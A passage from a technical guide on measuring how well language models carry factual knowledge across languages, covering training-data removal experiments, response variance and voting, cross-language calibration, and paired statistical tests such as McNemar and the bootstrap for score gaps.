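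Two of their other versions suggest a different reason for some of the errors. Models did worst when only the correct option was in another language. When only one wrong option was in another language, they did better than on the all-English original. They evidently tended to avoid the option that looked out of place, whether or not it was correct.

With five languages, no single option stands out, but a model may still favour the English one, and the mixture may be harder to read. A tester who uses this format should compare the model's accuracy on questions whose correct option is in English with its accuracy on the rest. ECLeKTic avoids both problems because each prompt is in one language and has no options.

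### Removing facts from the training text

Neither test can guarantee that a fact was absent from a model's training text in the target language. Oji, Braun and colleagues (2026) came closer in *Probing Factual Knowledge Transfer with Training Data Interventions* by controlling that text. They further trained an English model with 572 million parameters on about 60 billion tokens of Persian, with some English mixed in to keep it from forgetting. They removed 500 facts from the Persian text, including that Albert Einstein died in Princeton.

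A model trained in this way could get a fact right in Persian by three causal paths:

- It learned the fact from English text and can use it in Persian. This is the transfer that Oji and colleagues wanted to measure.
- It learned the fact from Persian text.
- It guessed from a cue, for example by choosing an Iranian city for someone with a Persian name.

Removing the facts was meant to block the second path, and choosing the wrong answers carefully was meant to limit the third. For each fact, the model assigned probabilities to Persian sentences containing the correct answer or one of four wrong ones, and the most probable answer counted as its choice. The easy wrong answers were picked at random from other facts of the same kind. The hard ones were close to the truth, such as other Iranian cities for an Iranian's birthplace, or the largest non-capital city for a country's capital.

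These are the results in Persian with hard wrong answers:

| Persian training text | All facts | Facts right in English | Facts wrong in English |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 26.0% | 27.5% | 24.1% |
| Complete | 46.6% | 59.7% | 32.1% |
| No sentence with both names | 40.0% | 48.9% | 30.1% |
| No sentence with the subject | 32.4% | 39.9% | 24.4% |
| Random sentences removed | 47.2% | 61.6% | 30.1% |

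Removing the sentences that mention both Einstein and Princeton was not enough, because a text can name Einstein in one sentence and say in the next that he died in Princeton. Of the facts the model got wrong in English, it still got 30.1% right in Persian after this removal, almost as many as with the complete text. The model is unlikely to have carried those facts over from English.

Removing every sentence that names Einstein lowered this figure to 24.4%, about the same as for the model with no Persian training. When Oji and colleagues instead removed a similar amount of text at random but kept all the sentences about the facts, accuracy stayed at 47.2%, so the smaller amount of text did not cause the drop.

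The 39.9% in the fourth row is the transfer score. The model got 258 of the 500 facts right in English, and 103 of those right in Persian as well. Some of the 103 must be guesses. Suppose a share *p* of the 258 facts carried over, and the model guessed the others as successfully as it guessed the facts it had wrong in English:

p + (1 − p) × 0.244 = 0.399

This gives *p* = 0.205, so only about a fifth of the facts carried over. The true share is probably somewhat higher, because some of the 258 English answers were also lucky guesses, with no knowledge to carry over. With easy wrong answers, the transfer score was 49.9%, so a tester who used only those would have overestimated the transfer.

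Oji and colleagues also report that facts about Persian subjects, such as historical figures from Iran, transferred at close to chance (25.0%, compared with 41.5% for globally known subjects). They attribute this to rarity, since the typical Persian subject appeared 284 times in the English text and the typical global one about 196,000 times.

However, the model had hardly learned the Persian facts in English. It got 21.1% of them right, and guessing among five answers gives 20%. The 25.0% is 6 out of 24 facts, most of which the model had probably guessed in English too. This suggests that the model had little to transfer, but it doesn't show whether rare facts a model does know would transfer.

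The trend across all 500 facts is better evidence that frequency matters. Subjects with fewer than 1,000 English mentions had transfer scores close to those of the model with no Persian training, while subjects with 100,000 to 10 million mentions reached 46 to 51%. Even for the most familiar subjects, those with 1 to 10 million English mentions, adding the Persian sentences raised the score from 51% to 82%.

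### What small models can show about large ones

An experiment with a small model can show that transfer between languages isn't automatic, and it can isolate a cause. Gaber, Dolev and colleagues (2026), in *Why Pretraining Fails to Share Cross-Lingual Knowledge*, trained models from scratch on two languages and inserted 2,048 invented facts, such as the existence of a company that sells silver-plated bicycles. Each fact appeared about 0, 20, 100 or 1,000 times in each language. They then estimated how much each appearance raised accuracy:

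accuracy in A = α + β_A × (appearances in A) + β_B × (appearances in B)

transfer value = 100 × β_B ÷ β_A

A value of 100% means that reading a fact in Arabic helps a model answer in English as much as reading it in English does. The average across both directions, Arabic to English and English to Arabic, was 0.9% for a model with 360 million parameters and 5.9% for one with 7 billion.

To find a cause, they trained models on two copies of English that were identical except that each had its own set of tokens. The transfer value was −2.6% in the small model and −1.5% in the larger one, effectively no transfer. Separate tokens alone can keep a model from sharing facts between languages, even when grammar and vocabulary are the same. This may help explain the effect of script, because languages that share a script also share some tokens.

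Separate tokens are only part of the explanation for real languages. When Gaber and colleagues replaced each Arabic word with the tokens of its English counterpart, the value rose to about 12.5% at both sizes, far below 100%. Mixing translated words into the training text instead raised the value only to 2.2%. However, Chua and colleagues had narrowed the gap in existing models by training them further on mixed-language text.

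We can infer little about current commercial models from the size of these effects. The models in both experiments were trained on only two languages and answered without reasoning. Larger models are trained on many more languages and may also learn from translations that connect names across scripts. Gemini 2.0 Pro's transfer score of 65.0% is well above the Persian model's 39.9%, but Gemini may have been trained on some of the facts in several languages, and the two tests differ in other ways.

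The evidence on whether larger models transfer more is also mixed. The larger English-Arabic model transferred more than the small one, but size made no difference with the two copies of English, and transfer in the Qwen 2.5 series levelled off as the models grew. Estimating how often a current model misses a fact in Persian requires testing that model.

### Recalling a fact through another language

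If a model has stored a fact but can't recall it in the language of the question, answering through another language may help. Diskind, Trainin and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-Lingual Exploration for Parametric Knowledge*, had models translate a question into another language, answer it there, and translate the answer back. They used ECLeKTic and CLIKE, a test of more widely known facts in 13 languages. This table shows the gain in percentage points over answering directly:

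| Method | ECLeKTic | CLIKE |
|---|---|---|
| Reason in the question's language | 6 | 7 |
| Answer through English | 9 | 12 |
| Answer through a language the model chooses | 15 | 16 |

In the last row, the model first considers where the fact comes from. On ECLeKTic, it answered 53.1% of questions correctly this way, slightly more than the 51.0% it answered correctly when told the source language.

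Part of each gain comes from reasoning. Gekhman, Aharoni and colleagues (2026) found in *Thinking to Recall* that reasoning helps models recall even simple facts that need no working out, although a false statement in the reasoning increases the risk of a wrong answer. The first row of the table shows how much reasoning helps without a change of language, and the other rows show a further gain. That further gain is more likely to come from better recall than from better understanding of the question, because the models did their own translating, and a model that misread the question would usually carry the mistake into its translation.

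Even on CLIKE questions asked in English, models were more accurate when they chose which language to reason in (75.5%) than when they reasoned in English (72.6%).

Diskind and colleagues also tried all 13 CLIKE languages for each question. At least one answer was correct for 86.3% of the questions, compared with 54.6% for direct answers. About two-thirds of that gain came from having more attempts, since 13 attempts in the question's own language produced at least one correct answer for 76.1% of the questions. A user also doesn't know which of the 13 answers is correct, and choosing by majority vote across the languages gave the right answer 72.3% of the time.

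### When languages disagree about a fact

An answer that looks like a recall failure may be correct according to sources in the language of the question. To study how models choose between sources in different languages, Ki, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Where's Waldo?*, gave eight models two Wikipedia articles about the same subject, one in English and one in French, Chinese, Japanese, Korean or Bengali, and asked the same question in both languages.

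When only the non-English article contained the fact, the language of the question made little difference for five of the models, including GPT-5.5. Three small open models found the fact 12 to 18 points less often when the question was in English. Ki and colleagues then put a conflicting version of the fact into the English article. Averaged over all eight models, the models gave the original version 55.7 points more often when the question was in the language of the article that contained it. When the researchers swapped the two versions, the models still gave the version from the article in the language of the question more often.

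The models had to choose between documents in the prompt, so the experiment doesn't measure recall. Conflicting training texts plausibly have a similar effect on closed-book answers. A tester can check this by comparing the "wrong" answers in each language with reference works in that language. If the sources disagree on a question, the tester should either remove it or accept both versions as correct.

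### Crossing the prompt language with supplied facts

A 2 × 2 test can separate recall from comprehension. In each language, the tester asks every question twice, once closed-book and once with the necessary facts in the prompt. The closed-book syrup question names the drug, and the other version adds that the dose is 15 mg per kilogram. A model can fail the closed-book version by misreading it or by not recalling the dose. When the prompt supplies the dose, recall should no longer matter.

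These numbers are invented to show two possible outcomes:

| Condition | English | Swahili | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Closed-book | 80% | 55% | 25 |
| With facts, outcome A | 95% | 92% | 3 |
| With facts, outcome B | 95% | 72% | 23 |

In outcome A, the facts remove most of the gap, so the gap was mostly recall. In outcome B, the gap remains although the model has the facts, so much of it is comprehension. The difference of differences measures how much of the gap disappears:

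outcome A: (80 − 55) − (95 − 92) = 22 points

outcome B: (80 − 55) − (95 − 72) = 2 points

In outcome B, the facts raise the Swahili score by 17 points and the English score by 15, so the model lacked many of the facts in both languages. Comparing the Swahili scores alone would be misleading, because the 17-point gain could be mistaken for evidence of a recall problem in Swahili.

Goldman and colleagues ran a similar test on Gemini 2.0 Flash. Naming the source language and the title of the source article raised overall success from 34.5% to 47.4%, and supplying the article itself raised it to 94.3%. Their two scores show that the model was right in the source language but wrong in the target language on about 21% of the questions closed-book and 4% with the article. Most of these failures to transfer therefore came from recall rather than from misunderstanding the question.

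Subtracting one gap from the other assumes that misreading lowers the score by the same number of points in both conditions. The drop may be smaller in the closed-book condition, because misreading a question makes no difference if the model would have got it wrong anyway. A tester can allow for this by comparing proportions. In outcome B, the Swahili score with facts is 72 ÷ 95 = 75.8% of the English one. If misreading reduced the closed-book score by the same proportion, that score would be 80 × 0.758 = 60.6%. The actual score is 55%, so comprehension accounts for about 19 points of the gap and recall for about 6. In outcome A, the same calculation gives 2.5 points for comprehension and 22.5 for recall. Both methods give the same main cause in each outcome, but a tester should be cautious if the results differ.

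Passages that make the questions too easy can hide comprehension problems. Suppose a model misreads one in five Swahili questions, but each supplied passage contains only one number. The model can return that number without understanding the question, so it might score 95% in English and 94% in Swahili. The tester would then wrongly attribute almost all of the closed-book gap to recall. The passage should therefore include plausible wrong answers, such as doses for adults or for other drugs. The tester can also run the passages without their questions to see how often the model still gives the right answer.

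Long passages can cause the opposite mistake because they give the model more to misread. In *Measuring the Cross-Lingual Comprehension Gap*, da Silva and Eicher (2026) kept the questions and answers in English and changed only the language of the supplied article. Across 16 languages, word overlap with the correct answer averaged 0.078 lower than with the English article, a drop of about 17%. *Do Language Models Reason Across Languages?* (2026) reports that answers also got worse when supplied documents were in a different language from the question. On two-step questions, changing the language of the document needed for the second step lowered a similar score by 8.5 points out of 100, compared with only 0.8 for the document needed for the first step.

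If a gap remains when the prompt supplies the facts, it may therefore come from the passage instead of the question. Supplying one or two sentences in the language of the question, rather than a whole article, reduces this risk. The closed-book prompts can include irrelevant sentences of the same length, so that the two conditions differ only in whether the prompt contains the facts needed to answer.

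## Repeating each prompt to see whether answers are wrong or only unsteady

A single attempt at a question can't show whether a model lacks the answer or gives it unreliably. Suppose a model gives the right dose in six attempts out of ten, in both English and Swahili. With one attempt in each language, it will often be right in English and wrong in Swahili, and the tester will wrongly record a knowledge-access failure. If the model is this unsteady on every question, it will answer correctly in Swahili only about 60% of the questions it got right in English. Its transfer score will then be about 60%, even though it is equally reliable in both languages.

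In October 2025, researchers at Google DeepMind argued that most of the language gap on factual questions comes from response variance. They report that a model usually favours the same answer in the source and target languages, but gives it less consistently in the target language. If they are right, asking each question enough times and taking the most common answer would eliminate many apparent failures of recall.

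### The same favourite, held less firmly

The argument starts from how a model chooses among possible answers. Each answer has a score, and a standard formula called softmax turns the scores into probabilities:

P(answer i) = exp(score of i) ÷ sum of exp(score) over all answers

The DeepMind researchers describe the model's behaviour in the target language as a mixture of two cases. With probability π, the model uses the same scores as in the source language, multiplied by a number γ between 0 and 1, which shrinks the differences between answers but keeps their order. With probability 1 − π, it uses different scores, and a different answer may score highest. They call errors in the first case unbiased and errors in the second biased.

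Here is an unbiased case with three possible answers and γ = 0.5.

| Answer | Source score | Source probability | Target score | Target probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 66.5% | 1 | 50.6% |
| B | 1 | 24.5% | 0.5 | 30.7% |
| C | 0 | 9.0% | 0 | 18.6% |

If A is correct, one attempt per question gives a gap of 15.9 points, although A is the favourite in both languages. Taking the most common of many answers removes almost all of this gap, but not right away. These figures break ties at random:

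| Attempts | Source correct | Target correct | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 66.5% | 50.6% | 15.9 |
| 10 | 92.6% | 72.2% | 20.4 |
| 100 | nearly 100% | about 99% | about 1 |

Voting over ten attempts widens the gap, because voting takes fewer attempts to help when the most common answer has a larger lead. A tester who still finds a gap after such a vote therefore hasn't ruled out variance as the cause.

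Voting over repeated attempts makes the answers in the two languages converge only if the model's most common answer is the same in both. If that answer is A in one language and B in the target language, more attempts make the model more certain to answer A in the first and B in the second. If it is A in both languages but B is correct, the model does better in the target language on a single attempt (30.7% against 24.5%), but voting over many attempts closes this gap by reducing accuracy to zero in both.

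### How firm the target answer must be

The DeepMind researchers also proved a lower limit on confidence in the target language, where confidence means the probability of the favourite answer. It applies only to the unbiased case. If *c* is the confidence in the source language and *m* is the number of possible answers, then:

target confidence ≥ 1 ÷ [1 + (m − 1)^(1 − γ) × ((1 − c) ÷ c)^γ]

In the example, (1 − c) ÷ c is 0.335 ÷ 0.665 = 0.503, and its square root is 0.709. Multiplying that by the square root of 2 gives 1.003, so the limit is 1 ÷ 2.003 = 49.9%, just under the actual 50.6%. The limit and the actual figure would be equal if B and C had the same score.

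The limit rises with source confidence, so a model with very high confidence in German should also have fairly high confidence in Japanese. But this guarantee weakens quickly as the number of possible answers grows, which matters for open questions about years or names. With 100 possible answers and the same γ, a source confidence of 99% guarantees only 50% in the target language.

### What the experiments found

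The DeepMind researchers sampled ten answers to each prompt from five models: Gemini 2.5 Flash, Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-5 mini, GPT-5 and a DeepSeek model. They used ECLeKTic and about 2,000 MMLU questions with options in mixed languages. They estimated that 90 to 95% of items fit the unbiased case.

The model's answers in different languages also matched more often when it was more confident in the source language, as the limit predicts. This is weak support, because other explanations predict it too. For example, if a fact appears often in the training text, the model is likely to be both more confident about it in German and better able to recall it when asked in Japanese.

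On a subset of ECLeKTic questions whose answers are years, the average year a model gave in the source language and the average it gave in the target language moved closer together as more answers were averaged. With the largest number of answers, the difference in accuracy between the languages was no longer statistically significant for three of the four models tested this way.

They also tried to steady the answers without repeated sampling, by printing the question together with up to five translations of it in one prompt. No added translation used the script of the source language, so the prompt could not simply reveal the original spelling of a name. These are the gaps between source and target accuracy on ECLeKTic:

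| Model | Question alone | With five translations | Gain in target accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 10.9 | 3.1 | 5.5 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 8.8 | 3.2 | 4.8 |
| GPT-5 mini | 3.8 | −1.7 | 5.2 |
| GPT-5 | 6.0 | 3.4 | 3.9 |
| DeepSeek | 13.4 | 8.5 | 12.0 |

Overall success rose by 3.5 to 12 points. DeepSeek gained the most, rising from 23.7% to 35.7%. Having DeepSeek translate the question into English before answering raised its score to 36.2%, so its gain may come more from English than from steadier answers. Translating first helped the other models much less, and slightly lowered the scores of both GPT-5 models.

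The translations also came from the test itself and had been checked by humans, and a user would not have translations like these. They didn't always help. On questions that came from Hebrew or Indonesian and were asked in either language, GPT-5's overall success fell from 46.6% to 31.0% with five translations, though few of ECLeKTic's questions come from those two languages.

Another of their experiments suggests that names cause much of the gap. When they kept the question in the target language but wrote its names as in the source language, the gap shrank by 60 to 70% for Gemini 2.0 models. A familiar spelling may make the answer the model already ranks first more likely, or it may let the model retrieve a fact it otherwise could not. Five translations supply several spellings of each name, so they too may do more than reduce variance.

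### Why temperature zero is not a vote

The temperature setting divides the scores before softmax, so halving every score has the same effect as a temperature of 2. Under the variance account, a model answers in the target language as if someone had raised the temperature. At a temperature of zero, the model picks the highest-scoring option every time, so that setting may look like a remedy.

But temperature acts on each token, not on the whole answer. In one of the DeepMind examples, a model at temperature zero gave the same wrong year, 1986, every time, while its answers under ordinary sampling averaged about 1992.

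This can happen even if the right answer is the most likely one. Suppose the right answer is 1881 and a model writes a year in two tokens. It starts with "187" 55% of the time and "188" 45% of the time. After "187", its most likely last digit is 4, with a probability of 20%, but after "188" it always writes 1. At temperature zero it writes 1874, which has a probability of only 0.55 × 0.20 = 11%. With repeated sampling, 1881 would be the most common answer, at 45%.

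Testing at temperature zero may also hide the difference between an answer the model would give consistently and one it would give only some of the time, because every pass rate becomes 0 or 1. To measure response variance, a tester should sample at the temperature users will have and keep it the same in every language. Bajpai and colleagues used a temperature of 0.7 throughout.

### Averages that agree and answers that don't

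Most ECLeKTic answers are not numbers, so the DeepMind researchers used a separate program to turn each one into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning. They then compared the average embeddings in the two languages. Similar averages don't necessarily mean that the model knows the same fact in both languages. Two towns in the same region may have similar embeddings, and the average embedding of several wrong answers may be close to that of the right one.

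A shrinking distance between averages is also less informative than it looks, because averaging removes random variation whether or not the languages agree. For two sets of *n* numerical answers:

expected squared distance = (difference between true averages)² + (source variance + target variance) ÷ n

Suppose a model answers a question with a year in each of two languages, and the average answers are six years apart, with standard deviations of 2 and 10 years. The typical distance between the languages is √(36 + 104) = 11.8 years for single answers and √(36 + 10.4) = 6.8 years for averages of ten, a fall of 42%. The important figure is the six years at which the distance levels off, because averaging more answers cannot reduce it further.

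The estimate of 90 to 95% needs similar care because it weights mismatches by size. When the two favourites differed on a mixed-language MMLU question, the mismatch was the change in the source favourite's probability between the languages. If the source favourite made up 60% of the answers in one language and 40% in the other, the mismatch was 0.2. This gives less weight to near-ties, which can easily reverse when there are only ten samples. But if the typical change was 0.3, an average mismatch of 5 to 10% would mean that the favourites differed on 17 to 33% of questions.

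Even if the model's most common answer is the same in both versions of the prompt for 95% of questions, the other 5% could produce a gap of up to five percentage points that voting over repeated answers would not remove, however many are collected. The 95% figure therefore doesn't show that unsteady answers explain 95% of the gap.

An independent test found no overall gain from voting. Diskind and colleagues had models answer CLIKE questions while reasoning in each question's own language. Accuracy was 62.1% with one attempt and 61.2% with a majority vote over 13, although the 13 answers included the right one more often than that. Voting raised accuracy from 66.2% to 70.0% in Spanish but lowered it from 62.2% to 54.4% in Hebrew. Voting should help where a model's most common answer is right and hurt where it is wrong, so the lack of an overall gain suggests that the most common answer was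 often wrong. Voting across several languages reached 72 to 75%, which would be surprising if the most common answer were the same in every language.

### The Persian result points the other way

The strongest evidence against variance as a general explanation comes from the model that Oji and colleagues trained on Persian text that left out the tested subjects. They took the most probable of five candidates as its answer instead of sampling, so random variation between attempts could not lower its accuracy. In Persian, the model still missed most of the facts it got right in English. If Persian had only brought the candidates' probabilities closer together without changing their order, the model would have chosen the same candidate in both languages.

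They also compared the model's rankings of all five candidates. If the scores had only flattened, their order would be unchanged and the rank correlation would be 100 on their scale. It was 14.6 without the subjects and 24.8 with the complete Persian text. The 14.6 is far below 100, although 100 is an unrealistic target because the wording of the test sentences also affects the rankings.

Model size could explain why the results differ, since the Persian model is probably far smaller than Gemini 2.5 or GPT-5. But small size alone doesn't seem to prevent transfer. To measure transfer, Bajpai and colleagues plotted each question's pass rate in the target language against its pass rate in the source language and fitted a straight line through zero. A slope of 1 means equal pass rates. Four models with roughly 1 to 4 billion parameters had slopes of 0.5 to 0.8 across three tests. On ECLeKTic,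 GPT-OSS 20B and the six-times-larger 120B both had a slope of about 0.82, although the larger model had higher target accuracy (25.4% against 18.0%) because it answered more questions correctly in the source language.

Another difference is whether the model's training data mentioned the subject in the target language. The Persian model's data did not, whereas a commercial model's data may have included a name in Japanese even if it never included the fact. Including the name isn't enough by itself, however. When Oji and colleagues restored the names to the training data in neutral Persian sentences, accuracy fell from 32.4% to 28.0%, perhaps because the repetitive sentences trained the model to associate the names with little else.

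A large model also does not always need to have seen the name in the language of the question. The DeepMind researchers describe a question about Pavagadh, an Indian temple site whose name they found on the web only in Hindi, English and Korean. Models answered it correctly in almost every language. Across ECLeKTic, the number of languages in which a name appeared was a poor predictor of the number in which models answered correctly.

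Script may also matter, since Persian and English use different ones. Bajpai and colleagues found an average slope on ECLeKTic of 0.79 between languages that share a script and 0.62 between languages that don't, but script made almost no difference on MGSM. Most likely, large multilingual models often favour the same answer across languages, while a small bilingual model often has no favoured answer to carry over when its training text in the target language doesn't cover the subject. Removing facts from the training text of a large multilingual model could test this directly.

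### Reading pass rates question by question

Average accuracy doesn't show whether a model's answers are unsteady or whether it consistently gets some questions wrong. Suppose a model is right on 90% of attempts at every question in the source language and averages 45% in the target language. In the target language, it might be right 45% of the time on every question, or 90% of the time on half the questions and never on the rest. Bajpai and colleagues' slope would be 0.5 in both cases, but voting across attempts could help only in the first.

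The tester therefore needs to look at each question separately:

| Source | Target | Likely meaning |
|---|---|---|
| 9 or 10 right | 4 to 7 right, errors scattered | The same favourite, held less firmly |
| 9 or 10 right | 0 right, one repeated wrong answer | A different favourite |
| 9 or 10 right | 0 right, errors scattered | No accessible answer, or one too weak for ten attempts to show |
| 0 right | 0 right, the same wrong answer | A shared mistake that voting will reinforce |

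Ten attempts are enough to tell very different pass rates apart. If the true target pass rate is 50.6%, the chance of ten misses in a row is less than one in a thousand. But ten attempts are too few to identify the model's most common answer when it is only slightly more common than the next.

When questions are chosen because the model did well on them in the source language, its pass rate on them is partly luck. A second batch of ten attempts in the source language shows how far the pass rate drops for that reason alone. A wrong answer that repeats in only one language may also come from a translation error. The DeepMind researchers checked some questions on which the languages still disagreed after voting and found such errors. In one, the name of a festival, Rock Basement, had become "Rock Cellar" in Chinese.

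### When confidence does not fall with accuracy

In November 2026, Du and colleagues found that 25 models lost more accuracy than confidence when prompted in languages other than English. The models have 26 to 57 billion parameters, and other software uses their option probabilities to decide whether to act. Across 13 languages, accuracy on parallel items was on average 3.5 points lower than in English, but confidence was only 1.8 points lower. Overconfidence grew in 301 of the 325 combinations of model and language. If another language only flattened the scores, a program that always takes the top option would be less confident in Tamil than in English but equally accurate.

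These models were scored on their top option, so the loss must come from questions where that option changed, whether because of the model or a faulty translation. The top option could still be the same across languages on most questions, since a change on a few percent of them is enough to lose 3.5 points.

This causes practical problems when software accepts only answers above a confidence threshold. For each model, Du and colleagues set the threshold so that 95% of the accepted English answers were correct, then applied it to the other languages.

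| Language | Change in accuracy (points) | Change in confidence (points) | Accepted answers correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tamil | −7.8 | −5.0 | 90.0% |
| Swahili | −7.3 | −3.9 | 90.6% |
| Hindi | −4.8 | −2.9 | 91.3% |
| Arabic | −4.1 | −1.8 | 92.4% |
| French | −1.8 | −0.9 | 93.5% |
| Malay | −1.6 | −1.3 | 93.8% |

In Tamil, the share of accepted answers that were wrong rose from 5% to 10%. These averages include some machine-translated items, and accuracy fell more on human translations alone (4.1 points). On reasoning tasks, accuracy and confidence both fell by 1.4 points, but on knowledge tasks accuracy fell by 6.5 points and confidence by only 3.3.

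Setting a separate threshold for each language restores the accuracy of accepted answers. With 500 labelled items per language, that accuracy reached 94.9% on new items, and even 50 items gave 93.7%. But getting back to 95% in Tamil meant accepting only 60% of answers, compared with 85% in English, because confidence also separated right answers from wrong ones less well in Tamil. On the items matched between the two languages, a randomly chosen right answer had higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one 89.5% of the time in English and 85.3% of the time in Tamil.

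Du and colleagues also tried temperature scaling, which divides all of a model's scores by one number chosen to make its confidence match its accuracy. Fitting that number separately for each language, on 500 items, cut the calibration error from 4.1% to 2.9%. Accuracy stayed the same because the scaling doesn't change which option scores highest. Reusing the English number made the models underconfident by 2.1 points in other languages.

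These models may not behave like chatbots that write free text. Calibration outside English also varies with how developers train a model. *Beyond the Final Layer* reports that Llama 3 was well calibrated only in English, while Aya, a model built for many languages, was overconfident in all of them, including English.

The language used to ask a model for its confidence can also change the result. Yeom, Sok and colleagues (2026), in *Disentangling Question, Response, and Verifier Languages in Multilingual P(True) Self-Evaluation*, asked ten open models whether their own answers were true and took the probability of "True" as each model's confidence. When they kept each answer fixed and changed only the language of this follow-up question, among six languages, the calibration error moved by up to 0.04. The average errors for the three tests were between 0.27 and 0.37. A tester who translates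 the follow-up question along with everything else can therefore mistake the effect of that translation for a difference in how well the model judges its answers.

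## Computing the difference and its uncertainty

In the earlier example, a model answers 240 of 250 questions correctly in English and 228 in French, a gap of 4.8 percentage points. Before reporting that the model is less accurate in French, a tester needs to know how easily chance could produce a gap that large.

### Pairing the questions

Both scores come from the same 250 questions, so the tester can compare the results question by question. A question counts as lost if the model answers it correctly only in English, and as gained if the model answers it correctly only in French. Questions with the same result in both languages don't affect the gap.

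The exact McNemar test treats each lost or gained question as the toss of a fair coin, which is how they would behave if the model were equally good in both languages. With 20 lost and 8 gained, the p-value is the chance that 28 tosses split at least as unevenly as 20 to 8, in either direction:

p = 2 × P(20 or more heads in 28 tosses) = 2 × 0.0178 = 0.036

The same 12-question gap can be strong or weak evidence, depending on how many questions changed:

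| Lost | Gained | Exact p | 95% interval for the gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 0 | 0.0005 | 2.2 to 7.4 |
| 20 | 8 | 0.036 | 0.7 to 8.9 |
| 22 | 10 | 0.050 | 0.4 to 9.2 |

The intervals use a normal approximation, so they can disagree slightly with the exact test near the usual threshold of 0.05. Their standard error, with *n* questions, is:

√[lost + gained − (lost − gained)² ÷ n] ÷ n

The two totals alone give an interval of 0.5 to 9.1 in all three cases. Pairing therefore narrows the interval a lot when the model fails mostly the same questions in both languages, and hardly at all when it fails different ones.

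A full report of the second case would read: "We asked the model 250 parallel questions, once in each language. Switching to French made 20 correct answers wrong and 8 wrong answers correct. Accuracy was 4.8 points lower in French (95% interval 0.7 to 8.9, exact McNemar p = 0.036)."

*When LLMs get significantly worse* (2026) uses a one-sided version of the test, which counts only splits in the expected direction and so halves these p-values. That suits its purpose of detecting whether an optimised copy of a model has become worse. A comparison of languages should usually be two-sided, because models sometimes do better in a language other than English.

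### How many lost questions are enough

After Peter and colleagues corrected MGSM, GPT-5 scored three questions lower in French than in English. If it lost three questions and gained none, p = 2 × (½)³ = 0.25. Because the net difference is three, any gain would mean an additional loss, and the p-value would be higher. With no gains, five losses give p = 0.063 and six give 0.031, so six is the minimum for a result below 0.05. With eight gains, the minimum is 20 losses.

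Testing ten languages against English makes a false alarm more likely than testing one. If none of the languages really differed and the tests were independent, each with a 5% false-alarm rate, the chance of at least one false alarm would be 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40%. The Bonferroni correction divides the 0.05 threshold by the number of tests, giving 0.005. Eight losses with no gains give a p-value of 0.0078 and nine give 0.0039, so a language now needs at least nine losses for its drop to be significant. A tester who cares mainly about Swahili can keep the 0.05 threshold for it by naming it as the main comparison before running the test.

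The tester can also work out in advance how many questions the study needs. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, gives a formula for comparing two models that works equally well for two languages. For an 80% chance of detecting a true gap of δ at the 0.05 threshold:

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × V ÷ δ²

V is the variance of the difference between the two scores on a question. With V = 1/9, detecting a gap of three points takes about 969 questions. The result with 20 questions lost and 8 gained has almost the same variance, so a test of 250 such questions can reliably detect only gaps of about 5.9 points or more.

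### A p-value that the results cannot produce

In *ChatGPT Prompting Cannot Estimate Predictive Uncertainty in High-Resource Languages*, Pelucchi and Valdenegro-Toro (2023) ran a pilot to decide whether to translate their instructions. ChatGPT classified 30 tweets in each language as positive, negative or neutral. It classified 17 of the German tweets correctly (56.7%) with English instructions and 21 (70.0%) with German instructions. They report a McNemar test with p = 0.03 and used translated instructions for the rest of the study.

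A net difference of four can't give that result. The smallest exact two-sided p-value comes from a split of four tweets one way and none the other, and it is 2 × (½)⁴ = 0.125. A split of five to one gives 0.22. Even the older approximate version of the test, which is unreliable for such small numbers, gives 0.046 at best. *Calculation and rejection diverge in language models tested at known mechanical limits* (2026) has a four-to-none split in one comparison and correctly reports 0.12.

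The pilot has two other weaknesses. Pelucchi and Valdenegro-Toro tested German because it showed the largest difference of the four languages they tried, so the threshold should have been stricter. In the main experiment, they sent tweets in blocks of 15. If they did the same in the pilot, the answers for the 30 tweets came from only two prompts per condition, and one misunderstanding could have affected many of them.

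German instructions may still have helped. A difference of 13 points would matter in practice, but 30 tweets are too few to establish it.

### Resampling whole questions

MGSM has 250 problems in ten languages besides English, which makes 2,500 answers. The answers aren't independent, because a problem that is hard in Thai is usually hard in Bengali too. Miller calculated the standard error of an Anthropic model's average MGSM score in two ways. Treating every answer as independent gave 0.86 points, and grouping the ten versions of each problem gave 1.62. The 2,500 answers therefore gave only as much precision as about 700 independent answers would.

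The bootstrap handles this grouping without a special formula:

1. Draw 250 problems at random from the 250, allowing repeats.
2. For each problem drawn, keep all its languages, wordings and attempts.
3. Recalculate the gap.
4. Repeat several thousand times, and take the middle 95% of the results as the interval.

Zhan and colleagues did this for MTM-Bench, where each item appears in 27 combinations of languages. They note that resampling individual answers would have made the results look more certain than they were.

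The interval accounts only for variation in what the tester resamples. In MTM-Bench, mixing three languages gave a joint success score 0.011 higher than changing only the response language, with an interval of 0.001 to 0.022. That interval accounts for the choice of items but not the choice of models. Twelve models showed the advantage, seven showed the opposite and one was tied, and a sign test on those counts gives p = 0.36.

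If a tester asks each of 250 questions ten times, the sample size is still 250, not 2,500. The tester should calculate a pass rate for each question in each language, subtract one rate from the other, and estimate the uncertainty from the 250 differences. McNemar's test no longer applies because pass rates can be fractions, but the bootstrap does.

*Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025) separates the noise between attempts at the same question from the noise due to the choice of questions. More attempts reduce only the noise between attempts. In one of Miller's examples, which has 198 questions, going from one attempt per question to ten lowers the smallest reliably detectable difference from about 13 points to under 8. Further attempts would help little, because most of the remaining noise comes from the choice of questions.

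*evalci* (2026), a free software library, does paired and grouped calculations of this kind from the output of common testing programs.

### Using paraphrases as a yardstick

The single English paraphrase suggested earlier as a control for studies of instruction language gives only a rough idea of how much wording alone changes the score. A tester can learn more by writing several versions of the prompt in each language and comparing the difference in scores between languages with the spread of scores within each.

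When every question uses the same instruction, the number of versions of that instruction matters. Suppose a tester writes three instructions in English and three in French, and every English one scores higher than every French one. There are 20 ways to divide six instructions into two groups of three. If language made no difference, the chance of one language's three instructions all outscoring the other's would be 2 in 20, or 0.10, however many questions each instruction was tested on. With four instructions in each language, the chance falls to 2 in 70, or 0.029. This calculation assumes the versions were written independently, not translated from one another.

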